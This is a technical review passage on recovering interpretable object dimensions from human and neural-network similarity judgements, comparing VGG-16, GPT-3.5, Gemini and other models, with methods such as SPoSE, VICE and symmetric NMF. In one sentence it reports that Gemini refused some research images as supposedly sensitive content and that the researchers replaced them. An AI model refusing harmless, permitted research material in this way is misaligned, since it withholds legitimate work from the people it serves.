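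SPoSE needs a cut-off, chosen by eye, to decide which dimensions are too small to keep. VICE instead uses the uncertainty in each loading. If a loading has a standard deviation of 0.1, its probability of falling below zero is about 0.1% when its mean is 0.3 and 16% when its mean is 0.1. VICE tests every loading this way, corrects for the number of tests, and drops any dimension on which only a handful of objects have a loading reliably above zero.

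VICE's developers compared it with SPoSE on judgements about objects, adjectives and foods. VICE predicted the answers at least as well, and its dimensions were substantially more reproducible across random starts, so part of the instability in the SPoSE fits came from the method. On the THINGS objects, Muttenthaler and colleagues report an accuracy of about 64% for VICE, almost the same as SPoSE's in the first fit. Pruning may account for some of the gain in reproducibility, since a dimension that rests on a few uncertain loadings is also likely to be missing from a fit with another seed.

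### How the dimensions got their labels

Zheng and colleagues first described the dimensions without asking anyone to look at them. They predicted each dimension's loadings on 496 objects from a published collection of 5,929 properties that people had listed for objects, using the objects that the two datasets shared. The properties with the largest weights became the dimension's description. One dimension was described mainly by animal properties, two by materials (metal and wood), and another by "is red".

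The people who supplied these words had never seen the dimensions, so they could not have invented a theme to fit a set of pictures. But this method can only use properties that someone listed. The median correlation between predicted and actual loadings was 0.58, which leaves about two thirds of the variance in a typical dimension unexplained.

In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had people name the 49 dimensions. Riesenhuber (2020) reports in the commentary *How the mind sees the world* that participants labelled most of the dimensions easily and with high consistency, for example as "food-related" or "red".

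Consistent labels show that people see the same theme in a set of pictures, but not that this theme influenced the original choices. A second experiment by Hebart and colleagues comes closer to testing that influence. Participants rated objects along the dimensions, guided only by example images with high and low loadings. Riesenhuber reports that these ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of the objects. People can therefore use examples to judge where an object falls on a dimension. Since the raters saw no labels, the result supports the dimensions more than the names given to them.

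In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (2025), a later study with the same task, labellers saw up to 21 videos for each dimension, arranged over seven levels from very typical to not typical at all. This arrangement helps a labeller choose between "dog" and "animal" in the three-unit network, because seeing the cat halfway down the scale is a reason to reject "dog".

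### Why these labels are easier to justify

People both make the similarity judgements and label the dimensions, which avoids a difficulty with networks such as AlphaZero, where a factor could track something that no chess player has a concept for. A dimension of human judgements has to reflect something that people respond to when they compare pictures, so other people are more likely to be able to recognise and describe it. If a label is doubtful, researchers can also ask new participants to use it, which voxels and neurons cannot do.

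Judges compare three pictures at a time and may never put their reasons into words, whereas labellers look for a theme in a row of pictures that the model has already sorted. If the top pictures show syringes, bandages and surgical masks, a labeller will probably write "medical", even if the judges grouped them mostly because they were white. Agreement among labellers would therefore not show which property the judges used.

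The dimensions also describe the workers as a group, because SPoSE pools all their answers. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the data came from 5,301 workers, or about 275 answers each. If half the workers always paired the tomato with the milk and the other half always paired it with the lipstick, the model would give the same probabilities as if every worker were undecided between the two. A dimension can therefore be accurate for the group even if no particular person uses it consistently. Groups may also differ from each other. Starting from the observation that people change how they associate objects as they age, McKnight (2022) used the 49 dimensions to look for differences in preference between people aged 25–35 and 50–60.

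### What depends on the objects and the task

#### More answers, more dimensions

*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, a study of brain responses, uses a later embedding of the same 1,854 objects. It has 66 dimensions and is based on 4.7 million judgements, about three times as many as the first embedding.

The increase from 49 to 66 dimensions is to be expected if the number depends partly on the amount of data. A dimension for a category can only emerge from triplets that contain at least two of its members. Of 1.45 million random triplets, about 12,100 would meet this condition for a category of 100 objects, but only about 114 would for a category of ten. With 4.7 million triplets, the count for the smaller category rises to about 370, which makes an extra dimension more likely to improve the fit by enough to outweigh its penalty.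 Neither fit therefore shows how many dimensions people use. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, treat it as an open question whether any limited set could fully capture people's behaviour in a visual task.

Far fewer dimensions seem to matter for a single object. Riesenhuber reports that six to eleven per object were enough to reach 95–99% of the first model's performance.

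#### The choice of objects

The choice of objects influences which dimensions appear. A collection with 100 tools and ten musical instruments provides much better evidence for a tool dimension than for an instrument dimension, however important music is to the people judging. Every object in THINGS is concrete and has an English name. A property that all objects share cannot affect the answers, so a dimension for "concrete" could emerge only if the collection also included abstract ideas.

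The original task used a single photograph of each object. If the photographed apple was red, its loading on "red" describes that picture but is little guide to apples in general. This was a problem for the brain study, whose participants saw other pictures of the same objects, including a green apple. The study therefore used CLIP to predict the 66 loadings separately for each image.

Replacing the pictures with words tests how much the dimensions depend on appearance. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* (2025) collected 1.3 million judgements about 1,388 nouns and found 50 dimensions. The similarities from nouns correlated at 0.83 with those from pictures, so much of the structure remains when people see no pictures. The remaining differences matter for labels such as "red", which may describe the photograph more than the person's idea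 of the object.

#### The question people answer

The usual instructions let each participant decide what "similar" means. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026), separate groups judged the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them. A spoon and a pot would be judged dissimilar by shape but similar by location. In the open-ended task, participants choose how much weight to give each kind of similarity, and different instructions would change those weights.

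Other tasks could give different proportions. People can also rate pairs, sort pictures into piles or arrange them on a screen. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compares eight such tasks and notes that researchers know little about how they relate. A label like "animal" or "food" might well still apply in a different task, but a label for a weaker dimension, such as a colour or a material, would need testing in each new task, because people could easily stop using that dimension when the question changes.

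The odd-one-out task requires only a choice among three items, so researchers can also give it to a neural network and fit the same model to the network's answers.

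## The same method applied to an image classifier and to multimodal language models

In June 2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published two papers that gave artificial networks the odd-one-out task and fitted sparse, non-negative dimensions to their choices. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) studied an image classifier and stressed how its dimensions differ from human ones. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied two language models and stressed how closely theirs resemble human ones. Both papers used the THINGS objects and the same 4.7 million human answers, so the human data can't explain the difference in emphasis.

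### Choices computed from activations

An image classifier can't answer a question about three objects, so researchers compute its choice from its activations. Mahner, who also led the 2026 work on symmetric NMF, and colleagues used VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of the VGG-19 network that Collins and colleagues factorised. They showed it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and recorded the 4,096 non-negative activations of the second-to-last layer. For any three photographs, they computed the dot product of each pair's activations and treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar.

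They did this for 20 million random triplets, which is less than 0.001% of all possible triplets. Each photograph still appears in about 2,500 of the sampled triplets.

The result depends on which measure of similarity the researchers choose. In the three-unit network, the responses to the dog and the cat, (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), have the same proportions, so their cosine is 1. The dot product gives more weight to strong activations, so by that measure the dog is more similar to the dog in a car (10) than to the cat (4).

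Mahner and colleagues then fitted VICE, a Bayesian method related to SPoSE, to the network's choices and to the human answers. The resulting dimensions explained 84% of the variance in the network's similarities and 83% of the variance in the human similarities, which is 91% of the human variance that was not noise.

They repeated each fit from 32 seeds and used split-half matching to correlate each run's dimensions with those of the other runs. For both VGG-16 and people, they kept the run with the highest average reproducibility, which had 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people. VICE's pruning rule determined these counts, so the 70 dimensions did not necessarily all appear in every run.

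The average can also hide runs that reproduced a dimension poorly. Before averaging, Mahner and colleagues converted each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives extra weight to values near 1, and then converted the mean back. A dimension with correlations of 0.99 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half would score 0.92, compared with about 0.75 for an ordinary average.

### The labels and the visual bias

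Twelve laboratory participants labelled the network's dimensions. For each dimension, they saw 30 photographs in five rows. The top row held the highest-scoring ones, and the lower rows came from around the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. Participants could suggest up to five labels. The labels for the human dimensions came from the most similar dimensions of an earlier SPoSE fit.

Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name. Some were about meaning, such as food or technology, and others were about appearance, such as round, green or stringy. A few mixed the two, such as "green and organic".

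Two experts from the same laboratory then rated every dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They first judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic (about what an object is or what it is used for), mixed or unclear, and agreed on 81.86% of these ratings. They also judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several or none they could interpret, and agreed on 90.00%. A third rater settled the disagreements.

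The human dimensions were mostly semantic. A larger share of VGG-16's were visual or mixed, which Mahner and colleagues call a visual bias. Raters could not interpret five of the 68 human dimensions, which accounted for 3.83% of the human embedding's variance. They could not interpret six of VGG-16's 70, which accounted for 8.02% of its embedding's variance. The same constraints therefore produced somewhat less interpretable dimensions from the network's choices.

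Four other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people did, according to ratings in the supplement to Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the paper. The bias was smaller in CLIP. In VGG-16 it was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the second-to-last. Du and colleagues found much the same in SimCLR, a network that learned from images without labels, where nearly all of the 32 dimensions were visual. So the bias can arise without training on category labels, and training on pictures paired with text, as in CLIP, doesn't remove it. The next section describes a comparison of 162 vision models that looks at what such networks have in common.

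Since the ratings came from a few people, Mahner and colleagues checked them by trying to predict each dimension's loadings from the meanings of the objects' names. Each meaning was encoded as 300 numbers learned from text alone. Semantic dimensions should be easier to predict this way than visual ones. For the human dimensions, the method reproduced the raters' division between semantic and visual with up to 90% balanced accuracy.

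This check supports the ratings of individual dimensions but is weaker evidence for the contrast between people and networks. It left out the mixed dimensions, which were more common in the networks. The main text presents the check as confirming the visual bias, but the supplement reports "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks" on this measure. The blind ratings are therefore the main evidence for the claim that people's dimensions are more semantic than VGG-16's.

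### Three tests that agreed with the labels

Next, Mahner and colleagues asked whether the network's dimensions responded to the properties in their labels. To compute loadings for new pictures, they trained a linear regression to predict loadings from the second-to-last layer. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension, and more than 85% in most.

The first test used Grad-CAM, a standard method for marking the regions of a picture that most affect an output, in this case the loading on one dimension. The heat maps covered the parts of the picture that one would expect from the labels.

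In the second test, the researchers used an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, to create pictures with very high loadings. They generated 100,000 random pictures, took those with the highest loadings on a dimension, and adjusted the generator's input to minimise

−α ŷⱼ − β log p(ŷⱼ),

where ŷⱼ is the predicted loading on dimension j. The first term rewards a high loading, and the second rewards a picture in which dimension j dominates the others. The generated pictures also fitted the labels.

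Finally, they edited photographs by turning a white toilet black, making a set of bottles more curved and changing the background around a manhole. The predicted loadings mostly rose or fell as the labels implied.

An edit is stronger evidence than a heat map because it changes one property, so the effect of that change can be measured. With all three tests in agreement, most readers would probably have accepted the labels.

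### Animals that scored low and cages that scored high

The labels did less well when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with the human ones. The network's similarities between objects correlated with the human similarities at 0.55. They then paired each human dimension with the network dimension whose loadings correlated with it most. A few pairs correlated at about 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. It took 40 network dimensions to account for 95% of the overall agreement, so the agreement did not come from just a few good pairs.

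For each pair, Mahner and colleagues sorted the photographs by whether they had high loadings on both dimensions or only one. In the "animal" pair, the photographs with high loadings on both showed animals. But some animals loaded high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, while cages, mesh and natural objects other than animals loaded high on the network's dimension and low on the human one. In the "string" pair, the human dimension included only string-like things, while the network's also included other objects. They suggest that the network's dimension may respond to thin, curvy shapes or to some other property of the image.

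A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance unshared, so the two dimensions had to differ on some photographs. But false alarms such as cages and mesh are not the random mixture of objects we would expect if the network's dimension were simply a noisy version of "animal".

An invented dimension shows how three tests could miss this. Suppose that it measures fine, repeated texture, which fur and feathers have in abundance:

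| Picture | Loading | Does "animal" predict a high loading? |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 3.0 | Yes |
| Owl | 2.8 | Yes |
| Wire cage | 1.9 | No |
| Dolphin | 0.2 | Yes |
| Plate | 0.1 | No |

A labeller who looks at the top two pictures will write "animal". A heat map of the squirrel will highlight its fur, which covers most of the animal. A generator that maximises the loading will produce something furry or feathered, because those textures have the highest loadings. Replacing the squirrel with a plate will lower the loading, as it would if the label were right. None of these tests includes the dolphin or the cage, which are the only pictures that show the label is wrong.

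Labelling a dimension "animal" implies both that pictures with high loadings show animals and that pictures of animals have high loadings. Looking at the top of the list tests only the first claim, and only for the most extreme cases. The labelling grid went further down than most, but it stopped at the 32nd percentile, so an animal in the lower two thirds of the ranking could not have appeared in it. It also showed only six photographs per row, so it could easily have missed a few cages among the animals.

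An experimenter can edit any photograph, but usually chooses what to change with the dimension's label in mind. Someone who believes that a dimension means "animal" has no reason to add wire mesh to a picture of an empty room.

The human dimension helped because it supplied a set of animal pictures chosen without regard to the network's loadings. For some labels, the categories in THINGS could do the same. They include animals, food and furniture, so one could check the loading of every animal. Human loadings are more useful for properties like "stringy", which have no such list. But they also contain errors, and comparing two separate human samples in the same way would show how many mismatches to expect by chance.

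The differences also affect individual choices. To find the dimension that matters most for a triplet, Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured the change in the predicted probability of the choice. In the earlier example of the tomato, the milk and the lipstick, "food" matters most, because removing it lowers the probability of pairing the tomato with the milk from 54% to 17%, while removing "red" raises it to 75%.

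Over 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same object for different reasons, so matching choices are weak evidence that they rely on similar dimensions.

### Asking language models directly

Language models can do the odd-one-out task in words. Du and colleagues gave the 4.7 million triplets from the human study to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both models are several generations old as of late 2026. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, and had to name the odd one out and then explain its choice. Gemini received photographs and instructions much like those given to people, which said to focus on the objects and use any strategy. When Gemini refused to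 answer because of supposedly sensitive content, the researchers replaced the image.

They fitted SPoSE several times to each model's answers, dropped dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with another, and kept the 66 with the largest total loadings. Further dimensions added little to the predictions. They chose 66 to match the number of human dimensions, so the equal counts are not evidence that the models and people use the same number of dimensions.

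| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices the dimensions predict correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling for such predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95–99% of performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Dimensions rated easy to interpret | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |

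Du and colleagues estimated the ceilings by asking each model the same questions 14 to 25 times. The ceilings are surprisingly low, given that the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was almost zero.

Across 20 more runs with different seeds, all of GPT-3.5's dimensions had reproducibility scores above 0.51, and 37 scored above 0.90. Gemini's dimensions were less stable, with 31 scoring above 0.80 and the lowest scoring 0.22. Du and colleagues used the same z-averaging as Mahner's group, but they used the same objects to match dimensions and to score the matches, which somewhat inflates the scores.

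As a control, they assigned 1,000 random numbers to each object, computed choices from these numbers and fitted SPoSE to those choices. The resulting dimensions had no recognisable theme. The method therefore doesn't produce categories like "food" from noise, so the themes in the models' dimensions must come from the models' answers.

#### Two sets of labels

Ten authors looked at the 12 highest-scoring pictures for each dimension and described them in one or two words, and the lead authors then chose a label. They also used pictures to label GPT-3.5's dimensions, although the model had received only text. A label such as "grainy" or "fluffy-related/lightsome" could therefore describe something in the photographs that GPT-3.5 had no access to.

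Du and colleagues also had a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label the dimensions from nine pictures each. By their own marking, its labels agreed closely with theirs for about two thirds of GPT-3.5's dimensions but only about a third of Gemini's. Some of the differences are large:

| Dimension from | Authors' label | Gemini 1.5 Pro's label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Modern life-related | Modes of transportation |
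| GPT-3.5 | Disgusting/dirty | Water infrastructure/urban utilities |
| Gemini | Grand/spectacular | Different watercrafts/vessels |
| Gemini | Multiple/repetitive | Secondhand goods/flea market |
| Gemini | Round/curvature-related | Obsolete technology |

Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the model's difficulty with abstraction. They may be right, but the pictures may also fit both labels. For instance, a row of rotary telephones and record players would fit "round" and "obsolete technology" equally well. A reader could distinguish the two labels only by checking the loadings of other objects, such as a new football or an old typewriter.

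#### What the models' dimensions lacked

Colour was the clearest gap in the models' dimensions. The human dimensions include red, white, black, green, yellow and orange. GPT-3.5 had no dimension for colour, while Gemini had "colourful" and "plant-related/green" but none for red or black. But GPT-3.5 separated fruit from vegetables and wild animals from livestock, whereas people had broader dimensions for food and animals.

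Part of the gap comes from the input, since a definition of a lipstick may not mention that the one in the photograph is red. Du and colleagues tested this with the open model Llama 3.1, using its activations to compute the choices. When they replaced the definitions with detailed descriptions of the photographs, dimensions for colour and spatial layout appeared, and the correlation with human similarities rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

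### Answers and activations can disagree

Du and colleagues had no access to the activations of GPT-3.5 or Gemini, so their dimensions describe what the models answered to a particular prompt. For two open models they could compare the answers with the activations. The table gives the correlations between the resulting similarities for 48 objects:

| | Answers with activations | Answers with people | Activations with people |
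|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers resembled human judgements far more than they resembled its own activations. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so the language part may account for much of the gap. Du and colleagues take the result as support for studying closed models through their answers. The result also means a "food" dimension in Qwen2-VL's answers need not correspond to any single pattern in its activations.

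The answers also depend on the prompt. In one example, GPT-3.5 disagreed with people who had grouped objects by colour, but it chose as they did when prompted to focus on "red" or "color". It could evidently use colour, even though no colour dimension emerged from its usual answers.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) cite the work by Du and colleagues as evidence that separately trained systems share a structure, but ask whether that structure is universal or only reflects the human conditions under which all the data arose. GPT-3.5 learned from text in which people often mention foods together and animals together. Its food and animal dimensions are therefore good evidence that the text contains this information, but not that every system would group the world this way.

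### The comparison with the brain runs through CLIP

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the same four people as van Dyck and colleagues.

The researchers trained a regression on CLIP's features to predict loadings for the photographs shown during the brain scans, much as *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* had done for the human dimensions. They then tested how well the predicted loadings matched the brain responses.

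In comparisons of similarity patterns within small patches of cortex, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. In predicting the responses of single voxels, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly matched them.

Every loading in this test is a weighted sum of CLIP features, including the loadings for GPT-3.5, which never received a picture. CLIP features alone predict activity in visual cortex well, so many sets of 66 weighted sums might too, especially when predicting voxels, where a further regression can recombine them. A set with random weights would be a useful baseline. Gemini's dimensions did outperform dimensions fitted to CLIP's own similarities, most clearly in the comparison of patterns, so Gemini's answers seem to add information beyond those similarities. But the test shows only that Gemini's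 dimensions pick out information in pictures that also matters to the brain, since it does not compare Gemini's internal activity with brain activity.

### Why the headlines differ

VGG-16 learned from pictures and category labels, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it would be surprising if their dimensions were equally human-like. In the two papers, people rely more on meaning than VGG-16 does and more on appearance than GPT-3.5 or Gemini. These findings are compatible because human judgements fall between those of the image classifier and those of the language models.

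The way the researchers obtained the choices probably matters as much. Mahner and colleagues computed them from activations, and Du and colleagues asked for them in words. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation with people was 0.42 when the choices were computed from activations and 0.70 when the model was asked. A fair comparison for VGG-16's correlation of 0.55 would therefore be one based on a language model's activations, not its answers.

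Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had models judge the similarity of pairs of natural objects. The small number of axes they recovered from these judgements also corresponded strongly to human ones. Because the judgements were again prompted, the results support Du's claim about behaviour but don't settle the claim about representations.

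The papers also use different criteria for agreement. Du and colleagues call a match between two dimensions strong if their correlation exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to 16% shared variance. They find strong matches for 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. They used a lower threshold of 0.2, or 4% shared variance, to count 38 dimensions common to people and both models. With 1,854 objects, such correlations are very unlikely to be chance, but the matched dimensions can still mean quite different things. Mahner and colleagues found cages and mesh in one of their best-matched pairs.

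Du and colleagues' labels suggest mismatches of this kind. Animals are listed among the dimensions that people and both models share, but GPT-3.5's dimension is labelled "wild animal-related", and it has separate dimensions for livestock, birds, insects and sea creatures. A cow could therefore load strongly on the human dimension but weakly on GPT-3.5's. Listing the objects on which each matched pair of dimensions disagrees, as Mahner's group did, would show how often this happens.

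### Training models on the human dimensions

The human dimensions have become a standard of comparison for other models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the published loadings as the human reference for 128 concepts. Researchers have also begun to train models on human similarity judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) did this with vision models, which then agreed with people more often on the odd-one-out task.

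In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (October 2026), E, Du and colleagues went further and trained multimodal language models on the 66 dimensions themselves. For each of 80,000 human choices, they used the removal method to find the dimension that mattered most. They gave its label to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote a short comparison of the three objects on that dimension. They then trained the multimodal models to produce both the comparison and the human choice.

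| Agreement with human choices | Before, answering directly | Before, reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The estimated ceiling is 68.7%. The test triplets were new, but the models had almost certainly seen the objects in training, since each of the 1,854 objects appears in about 130 training triplets on average. The gains therefore show that the models can handle new combinations of familiar objects.

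When E and colleagues' prompt named the dimension to consider, the untrained 4B model's agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, partly because it sometimes got stuck producing repetitive lists and never answered. Training the model on the dimension's name alone gave even lower agreement, 42.8%. Training another model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on the choices alone left agreement almost unchanged, at 56.2% compared with 56.6% before, while training it on the written comparisons raised agreement to 59.3%.

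These comparisons don't record how people thought, because SPoSE pools the workers' answers and the "most important" dimension may not have been any worker's reason. The text can also be strained. In one training example, the corset is the odd one out among a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank, and the dimension is "food-related". The explanation given for the piggy bank is that it could symbolise savings for buying food. When E and colleagues had another model grade a sample of the comparisons, it judged 93% faithful to the given dimension but only 55% free of forced associations.

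The training teaches the model the labels as well as the choices, so if "food-related" is a slightly wrong label for a dimension, the model still learns to explain choices by food. Finding a food dimension by fitting SPoSE to that model's answers, or finding the word "food" in its explanations, is therefore not independent evidence that models develop human-like dimensions. The human choices, loadings and labels are all public, so anyone making that claim about a newer model would first have to show that it did not learn from them.

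## Factoring similarity matrices, and what 162 vision models share

Mahner's group turned VGG-16's activations into 20 million odd-one-out choices because the human data came in that form. Researchers who only want to compare networks with one another don't need this step, since they can compute the similarity of every pair of images from the activations. Symmetric NMF factorises the resulting similarity matrix S as S ≈ WWᵀ, where the loadings W are non-negative. In 2026, Mahner and colleagues developed it into a general method called Similarity-Based Representation Factorization (SRF), which also handles missing similarities and estimates how many dimensions the data support.

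### Similarities instead of units

SRF needs a matrix without negative numbers. If the activations are non-negative, the dot products of the representations supply one. For activations of either sign, Mahner and colleagues use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns the distance between two representations xᵢ and xⱼ into a similarity between 0 and 1:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

They set σ to 0.4 times the median distance between pairs of images. Two images at the median distance have a similarity of 0.04, and two at half that distance have a similarity of 0.46, so the matrix mostly records which images are close neighbours.

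Working from similarities removes the dependence on a network's own axes. Suppose we rotate the first two axes of the three-unit network, so that the responses (a, b, c) become (−b, a, c). Changing the next layer's weights to compensate would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. But the dog's response is now (−2, 2, 0), and NMF can't factor a table with negative entries. The dot product of the dog's and the car's responses is still 2, and all other dot products and distances are also unchanged, so SRF's input is the same matrix for both versions.

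Factoring similarity matrices lets us compare networks whose units have nothing in common, because their loadings refer to the same images. But the loadings don't show which units produce a dimension, so an experiment like the one on GPT-2's weekday neurons would be impossible with W alone. If single neurons are as meaningful as Cammarata argues, the similarity matrix also discards useful information.

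As in ordinary NMF, rotated sets of dimensions would fit equally well, and only the non-negativity constraint can rule them out. It rules out more of them when W contains many zeros. The validity of the names people give to SRF dimensions therefore depends heavily on how well non-negativity reflects the way the network or brain is organised.

### Missing similarities

SRF minimises

½‖M ∘ (S − WWᵀ)‖² subject to W ≥ 0,

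where M contains a 1 for every pair with a known similarity and a 0 for every other pair. Unknown pairs don't affect the fit, but the fitted WWᵀ still predicts a similarity for them.

The algorithm keeps Z, a copy of the similarity matrix with every entry filled in. In each round it first adjusts W, one loading at a time, so that WWᵀ fits Z. With all the other loadings fixed, the squared error is a fourth-degree polynomial in that loading, and a formula gives a value that never increases the error. The algorithm then updates Z, setting known entries to a compromise between the data and WWᵀ and filling in unknown entries from WWᵀ. A running correction gradually forces Z and WWᵀ to agree.

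For odd-one-out judgements, Mahner and colleagues set the similarity of two objects to (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of triplets that contained both objects and c is the number in which people kept them together. A pair that appeared eight times and stayed together six times gets 0.7. Unlike SPoSE, this method ignores which third object was present. With the 4.7 million human answers about the THINGS objects, SRF still predicted 63.97% of held-out choices using 35 dimensions, compared with 64.12% for the 66 published SPoSE dimensions.

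### Recovering known dimensions

The true dimensions of real data are unknown, so Mahner and colleagues also tested SRF on similarity matrices they built from dimensions they had chosen. One parameter controlled how much the dimensions overlapped, ranging from each item belonging to a few dimensions to each being spread over many. SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when the overlap was low or moderate, and less accurately as it increased. This is expected, because spread-out loadings contain few values near zero. Adding noise reduced accuracy only modestly.

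SRF also worked well when some similarities were missing. Filling the gaps beforehand, with the median or with values from similar items, gave worse dimensions than leaving them empty.

In further simulations, SRF estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods: the scree test, which looks for the point where a matrix's eigenvalues level off, and parallel analysis, which keeps the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data. All the simulated matrices followed SRF's model, in which similarities are sums of products of non-negative loadings. The simulations therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but researchers can't check those assumptions as directly for a brain or a network.

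### Why hidden similarities are easy to guess

Cross-validation normally chooses a rank by hiding some entries, fitting the others at several ranks, and keeping the rank that best predicts the hidden entries. For similarity matrices this can fail, because the visible entries may already determine the hidden ones. The loadings in the dog-and-car example imply the following similarities, here with one pair hidden:

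| | Dog | Cat | Car | Dog in a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog in a car | 4 | ? | 1 | 5 |

If the matrix has rank 2, the dog and the car can serve as reference images. The cat has similarities of 2 and 0 to them, and the dog in a car has similarities of 4 and 1. For each reference, we multiply the two images' similarities to it and divide by its similarity to itself. Adding the results gives the hidden entry, which must be 2 × 4/4 + 0 × 1/1 = 2. For a matrix of rank r, the same method works with any r reference items whose similarities to one another form an invertible matrix R. If a and b list two other items' similarities to the references, the similarity between those two items is aᵀR⁻¹b.

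For n items, this takes nr − r(r + 1)/2 known pairs. With 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, that is 64,260 of about 1.7 million pairs. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the pairs, or 21 times as many. Random sampling requires more pairs than this special pattern, but the number still grows only slightly faster than n times r.

Without noise, the prediction error falls to zero at the true rank and stays there at every higher rank, so cross-validation can't distinguish the true rank from higher ones. When the data are noisy, it can select a rank that is too high. For example, if one photograph gets an unusual response by chance, all its similarities shift together. An extra dimension that fits this shift on the visible pairs will also predict it on the hidden pairs, so the dimension lowers the cross-validation error even though it describes noise.

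Mahner and colleagues therefore set part of the matrix aside before cross-validation. They first count how many of the matrix's main directions of variation stay stable when they remove random pairs. They then find the smallest share of pairs, p*, that preserves at least 90% of the structure along those directions, and restrict cross-validation to a random selection of pairs just large enough for each fold to train on a share p*.

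The aim is to train on too few pairs to determine the rest, but it is unclear how far the scheme achieves this. For the THINGS judgements p* is 0.65, so each fold still trains on about 1.1 million pairs, 17 times the minimum. Matrix completion theory gives the number of random pairs needed to determine the rest only up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so 1.1 million could be above or below it. The simulations are better evidence that the scheme finds sensible ranks.

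A wrong rank may not matter much for prediction. Mahner and colleagues describe symmetric NMF as fairly tolerant of it, and prove under several assumptions that fitting r dimensions instead of the correct r* causes a relative squared error in the loadings of at least about

(1 − (r/r*)^¼)².

Doubling the rank gives a lower bound of only 3.6% on the error, and the actual error could be much larger.

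The rank matters more when the dimensions are to be named because, as Mahner and colleagues warn, surplus dimensions can describe noise and still look meaningful. A fit with one dimension too many may split "animal" in two according to random variation in the responses. The top images of both would show animals, and a labeller looking for a difference might call one "farm animals" and the other "furry animals".

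### Stability over 30 starts

At the ranks that cross-validation selected, the split-half reliability over 30 starts was as follows:

| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance in similarities explained | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People arranging images of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 | 67% | above 0.99 |
| Ratings of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | 90% | above 0.99 |
| Ratings of varied pictures | 120 | 6 | 86% | above 0.99 |
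| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 61% | 0.96 |
| CLIP activations | 1,854 | 40 | 88% | 0.94 |
| Word associations | 8,647 | 268 | – | 0.94 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 98% | 0.91 |
| fMRI recordings from one person | 9,841 | 78 | 99% | just above 0.82 |

These averages could hide a few unstable dimensions.

High reliability doesn't rule out surplus dimensions either, because all 30 fits use the same matrix and so the same noise. fMRI recordings are noisy, so the 78 dimensions that explain 99% of the variance in the fMRI similarities presumably reproduce some of that noise. Fitting the repeated viewings of the same pictures separately would show which dimensions reappear when the noise changes.

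### A score for how widely a dimension is shared

A different network is a harder test than a new random start. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) applied symmetric NMF to 162 vision models, including convolutional networks, transformers and a few other designs. Some had learned to classify pictures, some to match pictures with text, and others to estimate depth or solve puzzles made from unlabelled photographs.

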